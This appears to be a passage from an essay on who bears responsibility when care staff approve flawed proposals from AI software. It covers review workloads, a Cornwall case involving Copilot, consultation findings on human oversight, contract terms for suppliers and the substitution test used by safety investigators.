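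Some of the manager's mistakes are predictable. If the software is wrong 17% of the time, 30 proposals a week will include about five wrong ones. If she catches 40% of the errors, like the reviewer in the earlier example, she will approve about three wrong proposals a week, or 160 a year. Most will do no lasting harm. When one does, it will look like one person's lapse, though the provider could have predicted the number of missed errors before it switched the tool on.

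A manager who had time to look into a proposal and chose not to has still done something wrong, and a rule that never blamed her would give her less reason to check. The social worker in the Cornwall case chose to use Copilot, chose to submit what it wrote and told the court that she had verified it, so it is hard to see her as a victim of the system. A manager whose employer gives her ten minutes to review 30 proposals has far less control.

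The advice to staff in Wales and Scotland is correct but incomplete, because a worker who "owns the final result" also needs the time and information to get it right. Lacey's participants insisted that accountability must remain with the professional, and that employers should build review, challenge, amendment and sign-off into the work rather than assume they happen.

Lacey lists "Human oversight needs clearer definition in practice" among the ten main issues from the discussions. Councils asked for earlier national guidance, even if provisional, and some of their in-house lawyers were looking for answers themselves. The discussions involved only four suppliers, two sector organisations and a meeting of 54 people from councils and the wider sector, but the ICO's evidence of inconsistent practice supports this finding.

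A provider can help prevent a moral crumple zone by recording which director chose the tool and who set the threshold, so that an investigation can consider more than one person. The manager also needs the power to switch the tool off, or raise the threshold, when she can't keep up. If she warns her employer that she has ten minutes for 30 proposals and nothing changes, responsibility for what she misses should shift towards the employer. A dated email will help to show that she gave the warning.

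The contract should also require the supplier to keep logs and hand them over after an incident, give notice of updates and known faults, and make the software show on screen when data is missing. The provider should resist any clause that makes its staff responsible for every error just because they make the final decision. A small agency will have little bargaining power, but a council that buys for many services could insist on these terms and let local providers use them.

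When someone is hurt, safety investigators often use a substitution test. They ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen, training and workload would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining Mrs Pryce's manager will not protect the next resident, because a replacement manager will face the same 30 proposals. The home should then correct the medicines list, reduce the number of proposals and check the other 29 the manager approved that morning.
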